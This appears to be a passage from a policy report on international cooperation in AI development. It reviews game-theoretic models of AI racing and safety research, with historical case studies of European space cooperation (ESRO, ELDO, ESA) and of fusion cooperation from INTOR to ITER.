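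In one of their calculations, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states avoid the most powerful available version of AI if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20 per cent, and both use it at every stage if the chance is below about 17 per cent. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to use it, making a disaster more likely overall. Only further improvements would lower the risk again.

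When states are more hostile to each other, they are already willing to use dangerous versions of AI, so safety research is more likely to help. A joint institute may therefore do more good by sharing safety findings between bitter rivals than between competitors who have been cautious. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they can offer a large one.

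### How much of the safety gain survives?

Gan quantifies the problem with a model of three competing AI companies. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. In the main case, the companies spend half their computing power on capability research, the most dangerous stage of development takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan took that last figure from a published scenario rather than estimating it.

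In the model, if safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies do speed up, raising the research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. This cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, and up to about a third when the improvement is larger. On these assumptions, risk compensation reduces the benefit of safety research, but the research is still well worth doing.

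Judging by Gan's figures, better safety research would also leave most of the case for deeper cooperation intact. A common limit on research shares would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6 per cent in the main case and 5 per cent with more productive safety research. Racing companies would therefore still gain a great deal from agreeing on a limit, though the benefit would fall from 69 to 61 percentage points. If a safety institute did replace such an agreement, it would more likely be because politicians or voters wrongly believed the institute was enough.

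In Gan's model, the effect of sharing knowledge depends heavily on what kind companies share. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. This resembles pooled development, because everyone works from a single frontier. Sharing only safety findings would not change the competition for first place. The results depend on assumed inputs, and the model covers companies in one country, not governments that fear each other's armies.

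Risk compensation has mixed effects on the chance of pooling. In the speed-times-hazard example, developers who double their speed face the same 10 per cent risk as before, so fear of an accident should push them just as strongly towards a joint project. But they would have less time to negotiate one. If they stayed at speed 1, the research would make them safer but weaken one of their reasons to pool.

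### When safety research favours restraint

Fudenberg and Koh describe conditions under which safety progress makes restraint easier. In their model, two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*. Once the more advanced company passes the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

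With a constant hazard *λ* above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace and race instead.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep to the threshold, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace with safety is stable and an unconditional race is not.

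With illustrative values of *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of *λ* = 0.6, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard lies between them, so both racing and restraint are possible. If research halves the hazard to 0.3, it falls below both cut-offs and only racing remains possible. If research instead raises the speed of safety progress to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The hazard of 0.6 is then above both, which favours restraint.

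A joint institute could either encourage or discourage racing. A technique that made reckless development less deadly would encourage it. If a research programme steadily raised the level of capability people could handle, developers would lose less by waiting, because those who kept to the safe pace would still advance quickly. Most safety research probably does some of both.

The institute could also help by examining models before their release. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 model of a similar contest, finds that companies facing high risks would stop if and only if their rivals stopped, but that poor monitoring turns the decision into a war of attrition. By revealing unreleased capabilities sooner, an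 institute could make a mutual slowdown possible and give states time to negotiate a joint project. This supports the stepping-stone hypothesis only indirectly, because companies can slow down together without merging their work.

### Learning how far ahead a rival is

Testing every member's models would also reveal who was ahead, which can make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states with different research capabilities. State *i* has capability *xᵢ* and chooses a safety level *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *kᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *sᵢ*. Its chance of winning against state *j* is

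*e*^(*mkᵢ*) / (*e*^(*mkᵢ*) + *e*^(*mkⱼ*)).

*m* measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The winner uses the technology safely with probability *sᵢ* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *η* to the loser, where *η* is again enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

When two states know each other's capabilities, a narrow gap tempts both to cut corners on safety. They are less tempted when the gap is wide, because neither expects cutting corners to change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one set of their calculations with high enmity, public knowledge stops being safer when decisiveness (*m*) reaches 6.

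The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, the first satellite, illustrates the danger of openness. Its public launch in October 1957 revealed a close contest, and the United States sped up a satellite programme it had treated as a low priority.

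An institute's tests could therefore help cooperation by correcting an exaggerated fear of a rival, or intensify the race by showing that a rival is just behind. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can wait for safer technology. When enmity is high, a capable state that has fallen behind may gamble rather than wait, and catching up can make it more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar response among people playing a two-player race. Evidence that two countries are close is thus most dangerous when each thinks a small cut in safety will decide the race, and less dangerous when both expect to do better by waiting.

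### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) identifies conditions in which sharing some technology can end a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making weapons. In the paper's model, a leading state and a laggard benefit from ordinary AI discoveries, but each wants to be first to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage. In each period, each state chooses whether to fund research, which may lead to a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both outcomes. The leader can also share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

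The leading and lagging states can agree that the laggard will stop its research and the leader will pass on one older discovery for every new one it makes. The laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader faces no competitor for the breakthrough. Fewer accidents occur because only one state is experimenting. If either state breaks the agreement, both return to racing.

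Whether the leader and the laggard accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. When ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard far enough behind will give up the race, sometimes without receiving anything. When they bring larger benefits and the breakthrough matters a great deal, the bargain requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win, while a leader three or more discoveries ahead prefers not to share because it will probably win anyway. Both accept the bargain when the gap is two discoveries.

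Cash payments are sometimes less reliable than shared knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap keeps growing until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard, expecting this, refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap steady, so the laggard can still threaten to catch up. Stafford and Trager also found bargains that hold even when one side cannot see whether the other is secretly doing research or hiding discoveries.

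The model's historical example is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, and countries without them demanded something in return. The final treaty included a commitment to exchange civilian nuclear technology. This bargain resembles the model, but its effects are harder to establish. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

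A joint safety institute could help start such a bargain by choosing which discoveries to share and detecting large secret projects. To that extent, the model supports the idea that limited cooperation leads to deeper cooperation. But the bargain leaves frontier development to the leader, who does not share the final breakthrough. Pooled development would become likely only if the laggard refused those terms and had enough bargaining power to demand joint control.

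## From ESRO and ELDO to the European Space Agency

In 1962, Western European governments signed the conventions of the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which would build scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which would build a rocket to carry satellites into orbit. ESRO survived a long crisis and took on new work, while ELDO never put a satellite into orbit. In 1975 the governments replaced both with the European Space Agency (ESA), whose Ariane rocket did launch satellites into orbit. The governments had pooled rocket development from the start, so ESRO could not have led them to begin it and can at most have helped them to try again.

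### Two organisations instead of one

The physicists who began campaigning for a European space programme in 1959 wanted a single organisation for satellites and launchers. By the end of 1960, scientists and politicians generally agreed that there should be two. *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000) explains that a launcher was expensive and risky, had obvious military uses, and seemed unnecessary for research because American rockets were available. NASA had offered in March 1959 to launch foreign scientists' experiments. French scientists also insisted that money for a European rocket must not come out of their research budget.

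The rocket project grew out of Blue Streak, a missile on which the British government had spent about £60 million. The government cancelled it in April 1960 because a Soviet attack could destroy it in its silos. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, hoped to save the investment by making Blue Streak the first stage of a European launcher. He was also preparing to apply to join the EEC, and a joint rocket would show that Britain was a willing partner.

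Few experts liked the plan. De Gaulle brought France in against his own experts' advice, partly because the French hoped to gain technology for their nuclear force. West Germany suggested building an American rocket under licence instead. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who had helped to found CERN, warned that Blue Streak's technology would be obsolete before the launcher flew, and he predicted disputes when parts from four countries did not fit together. In January 1963 de Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry to the EEC, which removed Britain's main political reason for the project, but Britain still owed almost 39 per cent of ELDO's budget.

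Fewer countries were willing to develop rockets together than to do research together. Denmark, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but stayed out of ELDO. Badenoch writes in *ESRO and ELDO* that neutral Sweden and Switzerland worried that a launcher differed little from a missile, and that the cost put off other countries. A joint AI safety institute could probably attract more members than a shared frontier laboratory for much the same reasons, but some of them might not want to go on to develop frontier AI together.

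### A rocket divided by nation

ELDO's rocket, Europa, had a British first stage (Blue Streak), a French second stage (Coralie) and a German third stage (Astris). Italy built the test satellite, Belgium a guidance station and the Netherlands the equipment for receiving data in flight. Australia provided the launch site at Woomera. Each government placed and managed the contracts for its own part, and ELDO's small central staff could only try to coordinate them.

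Blue Streak flew well on its own from 1964. The trouble started when ELDO added the other stages.

| Launch | What ELDO was testing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | First working second stage | The second stage failed |
| December 1967 | Second stage again | The second stage failed again |
| November 1968 | All three stages | The third stage stopped five seconds after ignition |
| July 1969 | All three stages | An electrical fault disabled the third stage |
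| June 1970 | All three stages | The nose cover stayed on, the third stage lost thrust, and the satellite came down in the Caribbean |
| November 1971 | Europa II, an improved version | The guidance computer stopped and the rocket broke up |

After the 1971 failure, ELDO asked Robert Aubinière, the head of the French space agency CNES, to investigate. His commission found Europa II "unflightworthy" and put most of the blame on management. For example, two German companies had built adjoining sections of the third stage, and the wiring between them broke basic rules for separating signals from power supplies. No company had taken responsibility for the whole electrical system, and ELDO's staff had no authority to make one do so. The guidance computer was a prototype from a fighter aircraft programme that had since replaced it.

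Costs grew just as badly. Governments had expected to spend £70 million, or 196 million units of account (each worth one US dollar at the time), over five years. By the end of 1965 the estimate for the same programme had risen to 335 million. In July 1966 ministers set a ceiling of 626 million for an enlarged programme that would also reach the high orbits used by communications satellites. Less than two years later a working group forecast a total of 710 to 770 million.

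The national division of work also made it hard to save money, because every cut fell on some member's industry. In 1965 a group of experts proposed a cheaper two-stage rocket without Coralie, but the group's French members refused to endorse the proposal. In 1968 ELDO's staff proposed saving 45 million units, mostly by simplifying the Italian test satellite and dropping tracking equipment from Belgium's share. Both countries demanded compensation, and Italy later refused to vote for the 1969 budget until the other members reduced its contribution.

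Britain threatened to leave ELDO in 1966, and from 1968 it refused to pay anything above the 626 million ceiling. It argued that Europe should spend on space only where it could expect an economic return, and European launchers then cost more than twice as much to produce as American ones. The remaining members planned a larger rocket, Europa III, without Blue Streak, but abandoned it in December 1972 because of its cost. In April 1973, France and West Germany also stopped Europa II, when the next rocket was already on its way to the launch site in French Guiana.

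### ESRO's crisis and the package deal of 1971

ESRO did better, although its early years were difficult too. In 1966 its Council refused to let it carry forward 122 million unspent francs. That left too little for its most ambitious project, a large astronomical satellite that would have cost as much as five or six medium-sized ones, and ESRO eventually dropped it. ESRO had expected two other satellites, TD-1 and TD-2, to cost 109 million francs, but by early 1968 the likely cost was two or three times as much.

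ESRO's members quarrelled over contracts, as Euratom's had. By October 1966 French companies had won contracts worth about twice France's share of the budget, while German companies had won contracts worth about half of Germany's. Italy was so dissatisfied that it blocked the budget for 1968. Krige and Russo point out that CERN had no comparable dispute, because few governments expected particle physics technology to be useful to their industries.

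A new director general, the mathematician Hermann Bondi, did much to restore confidence. He promised that by 1971 every member would receive contracts worth at least 70 per cent of its proper share. To get round Italy's objections, he used a provision of ESRO's convention that let a group of members pay for a special project on their own, and TD-1 went ahead without Italy. ESRO put three satellites into orbit between May and December 1968.

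ESRO's research budget came under threat despite the organisation's success. Several governments had become more interested in applications satellites, used for communications and weather forecasting, and France, Belgium and West Germany wanted a programme that also included launchers. In November 1970 these three countries threatened to go ahead without the rest. In December they proposed cutting science spending to 70 million units over three years, from the 112 million that ministers had agreed in July. France said it would leave ESRO in 1972 unless the others met its main demands.

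The new chairman of ESRO's Council, the Italian physicist Giampiero Puppi, spent the first half of 1971 looking for a compromise. The members adopted the resulting package deal that December. Every member would pay for scientific satellites but could choose whether to join each applications programme. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy together guaranteed 70 million units a year for applications from 1974 to 1980, which reassured smaller countries that a large one would not drop out and leave them with the bill.

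Scientists bore much of the burden of this. Most delegations thought a worthwhile satellite programme needed at least 35 million units a year, and scientists had asked for 43 to 47 million. France insisted on 27 million, which became the guaranteed minimum. ESRO also closed its research laboratory in Italy and handed its rocket range in northern Sweden to the Swedish government.

In Schmitter's terms, the 1971 deal was a case of spillover. It widened ESRO's scope, and the agreements that followed strengthened its authority. The communications satellite agreement, for example, barred participants from withdrawing unless costs overran by more than 20 per cent, excluding inflation. That rule addressed the problem Britain had caused in ELDO. But the pressure for expansion came mainly from governments. ESRO's record made it a credible home for the new programmes, and France's threat to leave forced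 the others to decide.

### American rockets and their conditions

ESRO could avoid the launcher question for years because NASA launched its satellites. NASA offered to launch the first two free, as a "christening gift". But in 1966 it demanded access to the data from any satellite it launched, even if ESRO had paid for the launch. European scientists objected strongly. NASA agreed only to let them keep privileged use of their data for a year, and ESRO, which had no other way into orbit, accepted.

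Communications satellites made access to American rockets a more contentious issue, since a European system might compete with Intelsat, the international satellite network in which the United States had a leading role. In October 1969 NASA invited Europe to help build the projects that would follow its Moon landings, including a reusable space shuttle. A European delegation went to Washington in September 1970 to ask whether taking part would guarantee access to American rockets. US officials said it would if Europe contributed about 10 per cent of the shuttle's cost, or $1 billion. They made an exception for any system that two-thirds of Intelsat's members judged harmful to its business.

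Britain and France drew opposite conclusions from this answer, each finding support for the policy it already had. British ministers thought the United States would probably launch anything Europe was likely to need, so a European rocket would be a waste of money. French ministers thought Europe could not plan a communications industry around a promise with such an exception.

The American position hardened in 1972. In June, NASA withdrew its offer to let Europe build the space tug, a vehicle for moving satellites to higher orbits. This left Europe little of interest to build except a laboratory that would fly inside the shuttle. In September, NASA said it would launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, unconditionally only if the satellite remained experimental. Commercial use would need clearance under Intelsat's rules as the United States interpreted them. Roy Gibson,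 ESA's first director general, later told SpaceNews that this "certainly strengthened Europe's resolve" to build its own launcher.

The supply of American enriched uranium had the opposite effect on Euratom, whose members dropped their joint enrichment plant once they could buy all they needed. If AI companies restricted a joint safety institute's access to their models, especially for commercially valuable work, the institute's members might find a shared development project more attractive.

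### The bargain of 1973

By late 1972 the largest members wanted different things. CNES had designed a launcher, L3S, that reused the planned first stage of Europa III but cost far less than Europa III. France offered to pay most of the cost and take the financial risk if its partners contributed and CNES ran the project. West Germany had lost enthusiasm for launchers after Europa's failures and wanted to build the shuttle laboratory, later named Spacelab, and learn from NASA how to manage large systems. Britain wanted a joint satellite for ships, and by July 1973 it had settled on the Marots design. The British minister, Michael Heseltine, also pressed for a single agency whose members could decide how much to pay towards each programme.

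Ministers accepted the outline of a deal in December 1972, but at a meeting on 12 July 1973 they could not find enough money for the three projects. NASA wanted a firm commitment on Spacelab by 15 August. The Belgian chairman, Charles Hanin, adjourned the meeting and spent two weeks visiting European capitals. When ministers met again on 31 July, Italy still could not commit. Hanin saw each delegation privately and asked for the most it could pay. Ministers entered some of the missing money in the accounts under "Italy and others" and reached agreement at five the next morning.

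| Project | Expected cost (million units of account) | France | West Germany | Britain | "Italy and others" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3S launcher, later called Ariane | 445 | 62.5% | DM 320 million, half of it subject to review | 11.25 million units | 6% |
| Spacelab | 308 | 10% | 52.55% | 6.3% | 21.1% |
| Marots | About 60 | 15% | 20% | 56% | 8% |

Each large country paid more than half the cost of the project it wanted most and a smaller share of the other two. Hanin recalled that each would support the others' projects only if they supported its own. Moravcsik's theory of state bargains would predict this kind of exchange. It was also much easier to arrange than a deal within ELDO, where there was only one rocket to offer and every member's industry wanted a share of the work on it.

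ESA's *Sixth European Space Conference July 1973* (2014) describes this second package deal as paving the way for the three projects and for a single agency. Creating the agency took almost two more years, while members argued about its leadership and money and four of them competed to host one ground station. Ten governments signed the ESA Convention in May 1975, and it entered into force in 1980. Ariane had by then made its first flight, in December 1979. The first version of the rocket succeeded in nine of its eleven launches.

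### Would pooled launchers have come without ESRO?

ESA took most of its organisation from ESRO. Lord Beswick, who represented Britain when ministers decided to set up the agency, told Parliament that it would take over ESRO's activities but only "selected residual activities" of ELDO (Hansard, 1975). ESA also adopted the combination of compulsory science and optional applications that ESRO had pioneered. Without ESRO, which could manage contracts and had put satellites into orbit, governments would have had to give the 1973 projects to ELDO, which had failed at both, or set up a new organisation.

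ESRO had some influence on what governments asked for, as Haas's theory requires. In December 1972 Heseltine wanted to turn a British national satellite into the European maritime project, but within six months Britain had instead chosen Marots, a design ESRO had studied. ESRO had also worked with NASA on early plans for the shuttle laboratory before ministers agreed to build it.

Ariane shows little sign of such influence. Its design came from CNES, and part of its first stage came from work on Europa III. Because of what had gone wrong in ELDO, France also insisted that a single agency and a single main contractor take charge. Governments therefore learned more about how to build a launcher together from a failed attempt at pooled development than from a successful research body. This fits Schmitter's view that dissatisfaction drives change, though ELDO's members acted on theirs only after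 a decade of failures.

ESRO's staff could not make governments cooperate against their interests. In November 1973 they recommended that the STAR consortium build a test communications satellite, because its bid was better on price and quality. Six of the nine governments that voted were worried about jobs and about keeping enough companies in competition. They rejected the recommendation, and the contract went to a rival consortium, MESH.

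France would probably have built a launcher without ESRO. CNES first proposed L3S as a national project, at an estimated cost only somewhat higher than France's contribution to ELDO. But a French rocket would not have been pooled development. ESRO made sharing the project more attractive because its new applications programmes were expected to produce satellites for the rocket to launch. Under the 1971 deal, ESRO would give priority to a European rocket for its missions as long as it cost no more than 125 per cent of the American price. France's partners also gained Spacelab and Marots in return for helping to pay for a rocket that several of them did not want.

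The strongest evidence that ESRO acted as a substitute comes from Britain. In 1968 the British government offered to increase ESRO's science budget by 6 per cent a year but refused to pay more for ELDO. That December it proposed moving £7 million of its remaining ELDO contribution to other purposes, including applications satellites. Because ESRO was successful, Britain could leave the launcher project and still call itself a supporter of European cooperation in space. Britain would probably have withdrawn anyway because it had serious doubts about Europa's cost, but leaving would have been more embarrassing without ESRO.

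ESRO seems to have made the second attempt at a shared launcher somewhat more likely. It cannot explain the first, which governments began at the same time as ESRO for separate reasons. The closest AI parallel would be a safety institute that worked beside a shared laboratory, such as the one seven European governments announced in December 2026, and gave its members a reason to stay together if the laboratory ran into trouble. The parallel is weaker for an institute that includes the United States and China, because ESRO's members were friendly countries trying to depend less on a more advanced ally, and none feared that another would use the shared rocket against it.

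## From the INTOR fusion workshops to ITER

Fusion research, unlike ESRO and ELDO, brought military rivals together. From 1978 to 1988, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community planned a shared reactor in the International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR) workshop, which met in Vienna under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INTOR was never built, but its successor, ITER, is under construction in southern France. ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

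### A machine too expensive for one country

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, but it must reach about 100 million degrees Celsius. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold this hot fuel, called a plasma, inside a doughnut-shaped chamber.

As Åberg (2021) explains in *The ways and means of ITER*, research groups had favoured several kinds of reactor, which made it hard to collaborate on one machine, until Soviet results in the late 1960s persuaded most of them to adopt the tokamak, a Soviet design. In the 1970s the United States, Japan and the European Community each began building a large tokamak. The next machine would have to work more like a power plant, keeping its reaction going for minutes and testing ways to make its own tritium.

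The Office of Technology Assessment told the US Congress in *Starpower* (1987) that such a machine would cost well over $1 billion and possibly several times as much. The entire American fusion budget was then $340 million a year, according to Porro's *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told*. Adjusted for inflation, that was about half its peak a decade earlier.

### Ten years of meetings in Vienna

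INTOR had some political backing from the start. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had endorsed cooperation on fusion in 1973, and ITER's short history *INTOR* traces the workshop to their meeting. Evgenii Velikhov, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, proposed the workshop in 1978, and its steering committee first met that November.

Each of the four parties sent four representatives to Vienna. In 1979 they met four times, for ten weeks in all, and between sessions they directed the work of more than 100 scientists and engineers in each party's own laboratories. The Japanese physicist Masayoshi Sugihara remembered these assignments as "homework". They took up little of anyone's budget. In *Bringing together fusion research*, Leiser put the first year's effort at 10 to 20 person-years for each party.

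Weston Stacey, the nuclear engineer who led the American team, described a typical session in a trip report preserved in Georgia Institute of Technology's *International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR) Workshop* (1984). For two weeks in January 1984, the parties presented their results on problems such as keeping impurities out of the plasma and repairing a radioactive machine by remote control. They then assigned tasks to complete before a session in May. Eight groups divided the work, and each party chaired two.

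In its first year, the workshop reached its main conclusion, that the parties could build the reactor and start it in about 1990 if they immediately expanded their supporting research (Stacey, Gilleland and colleagues, *INTOR*, 1980). The reactor would produce about 620 megawatts of heat in bursts of more than 100 seconds. It would consume about 200 megawatts of electricity and generate only 5 to 10 in its early years, because its purpose was to test components for a later power plant. The European and American teams estimated the cost at about $1.5 billion and the Japanese team at $2.3 billion.

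Seven more sessions in 1980 and 1981 produced a conceptual design, which the IAEA published in April 1982. Leiser expected the four parties to decide by June 1983 what to do with it, but they kept extending the workshop instead. From 1981 to 1985 the workshop studied costs and unsolved technical problems. *U.S. Contribution to the International Tokamak Reactor Workshop, Phase 2A, Part 3* (Stacey, Ehst and colleagues, 1989) summarizes the last phase, which examined new ideas and compared the parties' separate plans for test reactors.

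*Pre-ITER History Chronicled by Stacey* (Dean, 2011), a review of Stacey's insider account of INTOR, explains why the parties never started building. The heads of the national fusion programmes endorsed the workshop's findings but could not decide whether a joint reactor would serve them better than one of their own. Stacey found the Americans especially hesitant. By 1982 the Reagan administration had also decided that demonstrating fusion power was a job for industry. Sugihara called INTOR "a kind of safety net" for countries unsure that they could afford the next machine alone. The Soviet physicist Andrei Kukushkin began to lose faith in INTOR after about three years.

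From 1982 to 1985 INTOR was a clear case of encapsulation. In September 1984 the senior officials who advised the IAEA on fusion agreed almost unanimously that the workshop was valuable and should continue. According to Stacey's report of the meeting, none of them proposed building the reactor. The workshop may have made it easier for governments to put off a decision. But it cost too little to compete with a joint reactor for money, and there was no other serious plan for a joint reactor that it could have displaced.

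### From the Geneva summit to the 2006 agreement

In autumn 1985, the US and Soviet foreign ministers were preparing for the first meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet minister proposed adding fusion to the agenda at the suggestion of Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev on science. The leaders' joint statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. It was the last item on a long list, according to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*.

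The historian Patrick McCray stresses that the new political will came from heads of state, not laboratory directors. *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics* (McCray, 2014) gives several reasons why fusion suited these leaders. Scientists already had an international community and ways of exchanging information, and clean energy improved the image of nuclear technology. Practical uses were also so far off that sharing the technology seemed fairly safe.

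After the summit, the four parties did not begin formal talks until March 1987, partly because each had plans for its own next machine. Many European scientists suspected that the superpowers' project would never happen. In Washington, officials such as Richard Perle of the Defense Department warned that Soviet agents exploited open scientific exchange to collect militarily useful information. The parties therefore agreed to design a reactor without promising to build it. They named it ITER and folded INTOR into the new project.

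A joint team at Garching, near Munich, worked on the conceptual design from 1988 to 1990. For the detailed engineering, Germany, Japan and the United States each offered to host the central team, and none would withdraw. A task force found that a single site would work best and listed twice as many disadvantages as advantages for splitting the team. The parties split it between all three sites anyway and made Moscow the formal seat of ITER's council. Åberg attributes this to diplomacy, and to national programmes that wanted the work close to home. The reactor also grew as designers tried to satisfy every party. *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, published in Issues in Science and Technology and written shortly before construction was due to begin in 1998, put the cost at about $10 billion.

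By then most of the political reasons for ITER had weakened. The Cold War was over and oil was cheap. The US Congress was cutting public spending, and the American fusion budget had fallen to $232 million. The United States reduced its annual contribution from the promised $85 million to $55 million, then left in 1998. Japan asked for a three-year delay because of its financial crisis, and Russia could not pay its full share. The remaining parties halved the cost of the design by making the reactor smaller. They also gave up a main scientific goal, ignition, in which a plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating.

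The United States rejoined in 2003, when China and South Korea also became partners, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics. The six members then spent 18 months choosing between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. They were evenly split, and the quarrel over the Iraq war made agreement harder. In November 2004 the European Union suggested that it could build the reactor with China and Russia alone. Japan accepted Cadarache in June 2005, after Europe had agreed to joint investment in other fusion facilities. India joined that December, and the seven members signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, 21 years after the Geneva summit.

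### ITER today

ITER's members supply 85 to 90 per cent of their contributions as finished parts rather than money. Because every member wants to learn how to make the difficult components, several of them often make the same one. European and South Korean companies have both built sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that holds the plasma and is the first safety barrier. Akko Maas, an ITER official, told Åberg that any engineer would advise giving that job to a single manufacturer. ELDO had divided its rocket between countries in a similar way, and in both cases the division of work left the central organization weak.

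ITER's members originally expected to finish it in 2016, but it is now due to produce its first plasma in 2033 or 2034. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's share of the cost had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*.

Assembly has recently gone well. The reactor's core consists of nine large modules, and workers installed the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Europe delivered its last section of the vacuum vessel in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Workers installed the seventh module on 25 and 26 November. The target for installing the last two is the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기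 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

The project has also survived a collapse in relations between its members. Russia still takes part despite the European Union's sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). Pooled development has lasted in this case, though it has been slow and expensive.

### What INTOR contributed

INTOR gave ITER a starting design and people who knew how to work together. Kukushkin, who later worked on ITER, said ITER's figures were not very different from INTOR's. Ken Tomabechi, who had chaired two of the INTOR groups in 1984, led ITER's first design team. Boris Kadomtsev, the Soviet member of INTOR's steering committee, chaired ITER's scientific advisory committee. ITER also kept INTOR's system of home teams but gave the people doing the detailed work more say.

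In the 1990s Russia often failed to provide the staff and research it owed. Åberg thinks the other parties tolerated this partly because years of earlier collaboration had built trust. INTOR was only one source of that trust, because fusion scientists had exchanged results across the Iron Curtain since the late 1950s.

Governments had to approve and fund the reactor. *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999) argues that every major advance in support for fusion followed a large outside event, and that scientific achievement alone was never enough. INTOR fits this pattern. Its scientists declared the reactor feasible in 1980, but governments did not act until two leaders wanted a symbol of better relations. The same governments later delayed or left the project for reasons that had little to do with its design.

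Dean thinks a joint reactor would probably not have been a credible proposal in 1985 without the INTOR workshop's research. He had helped to run the American fusion programme and was sympathetic to Stacey's book, so he may overrate INTOR. The best evidence for his view is that Velikhov, who proposed INTOR, also brought fusion to Gorbachev's attention. But Velikhov advised Gorbachev on science and might have suggested fusion even without INTOR.

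INTOR probably made ITER more likely by having a plan ready when the politics changed. This is a weaker process than the spillover Haas described, because the workshop created little pressure of its own. It also means encapsulation need not be permanent. A joint AI safety institute that went years without new powers could still matter if an accident or a summit suddenly made leaders want a larger project. But INTOR had an advantage that a safety institute would lack, since its whole purpose was to prepare for the next machine.

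The Office of Technology Assessment noted that INTOR had raised no national security concerns, but that as "strictly a design effort" it offered no guidance on building or running a reactor. The parties had not had to settle the hardest questions, such as where to build the reactor, how to divide the industrial work and who could see sensitive technology. An AI safety institute that never handled model weights would be easier to set up for the same reason, but its members would learn little about how to share them.

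### Fusion in the 1980s and frontier AI

Fusion was an unusually easy technology for rivals to share.

| | Fusion in the mid-1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | No commercial reactor for decades | Companies already sell their models and compete for customers |
| Military value | Some components had possible military uses | The models themselves have military uses |
| Speed | At least 20 years before anyone could judge whether to build a prototype power plant | New leading models every few months |
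| Cost | Well over $1 billion for the next machine, which no government wanted to pay alone | Several billion dollars projected for the largest training run in 2028, which companies would pay |

The US Department of Energy called fusion "pre-competitive" and saw little commercial risk in sharing it. AI companies would lose a great deal by sharing their best models, so governments would have to pay them, compel them or build without them. Safety testing is more like fusion, because a company loses less by sharing a test than by sharing a model. So INTOR is a better guide to whether rivals could run a joint safety institute than to whether they would go on to pool development.

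Military concerns would also be harder to manage in a joint AI project than in ITER. ITER's supporters answered Perle that the project could deal with each sensitive component separately, by asking the Soviet Union to supply it, restricting access to it, or redesigning the reactor to do without it. Magnetic fusion research was also unclassified. In a joint AI project, the most sensitive item would be the trained model, which the members could not design around because it is what they would be building.

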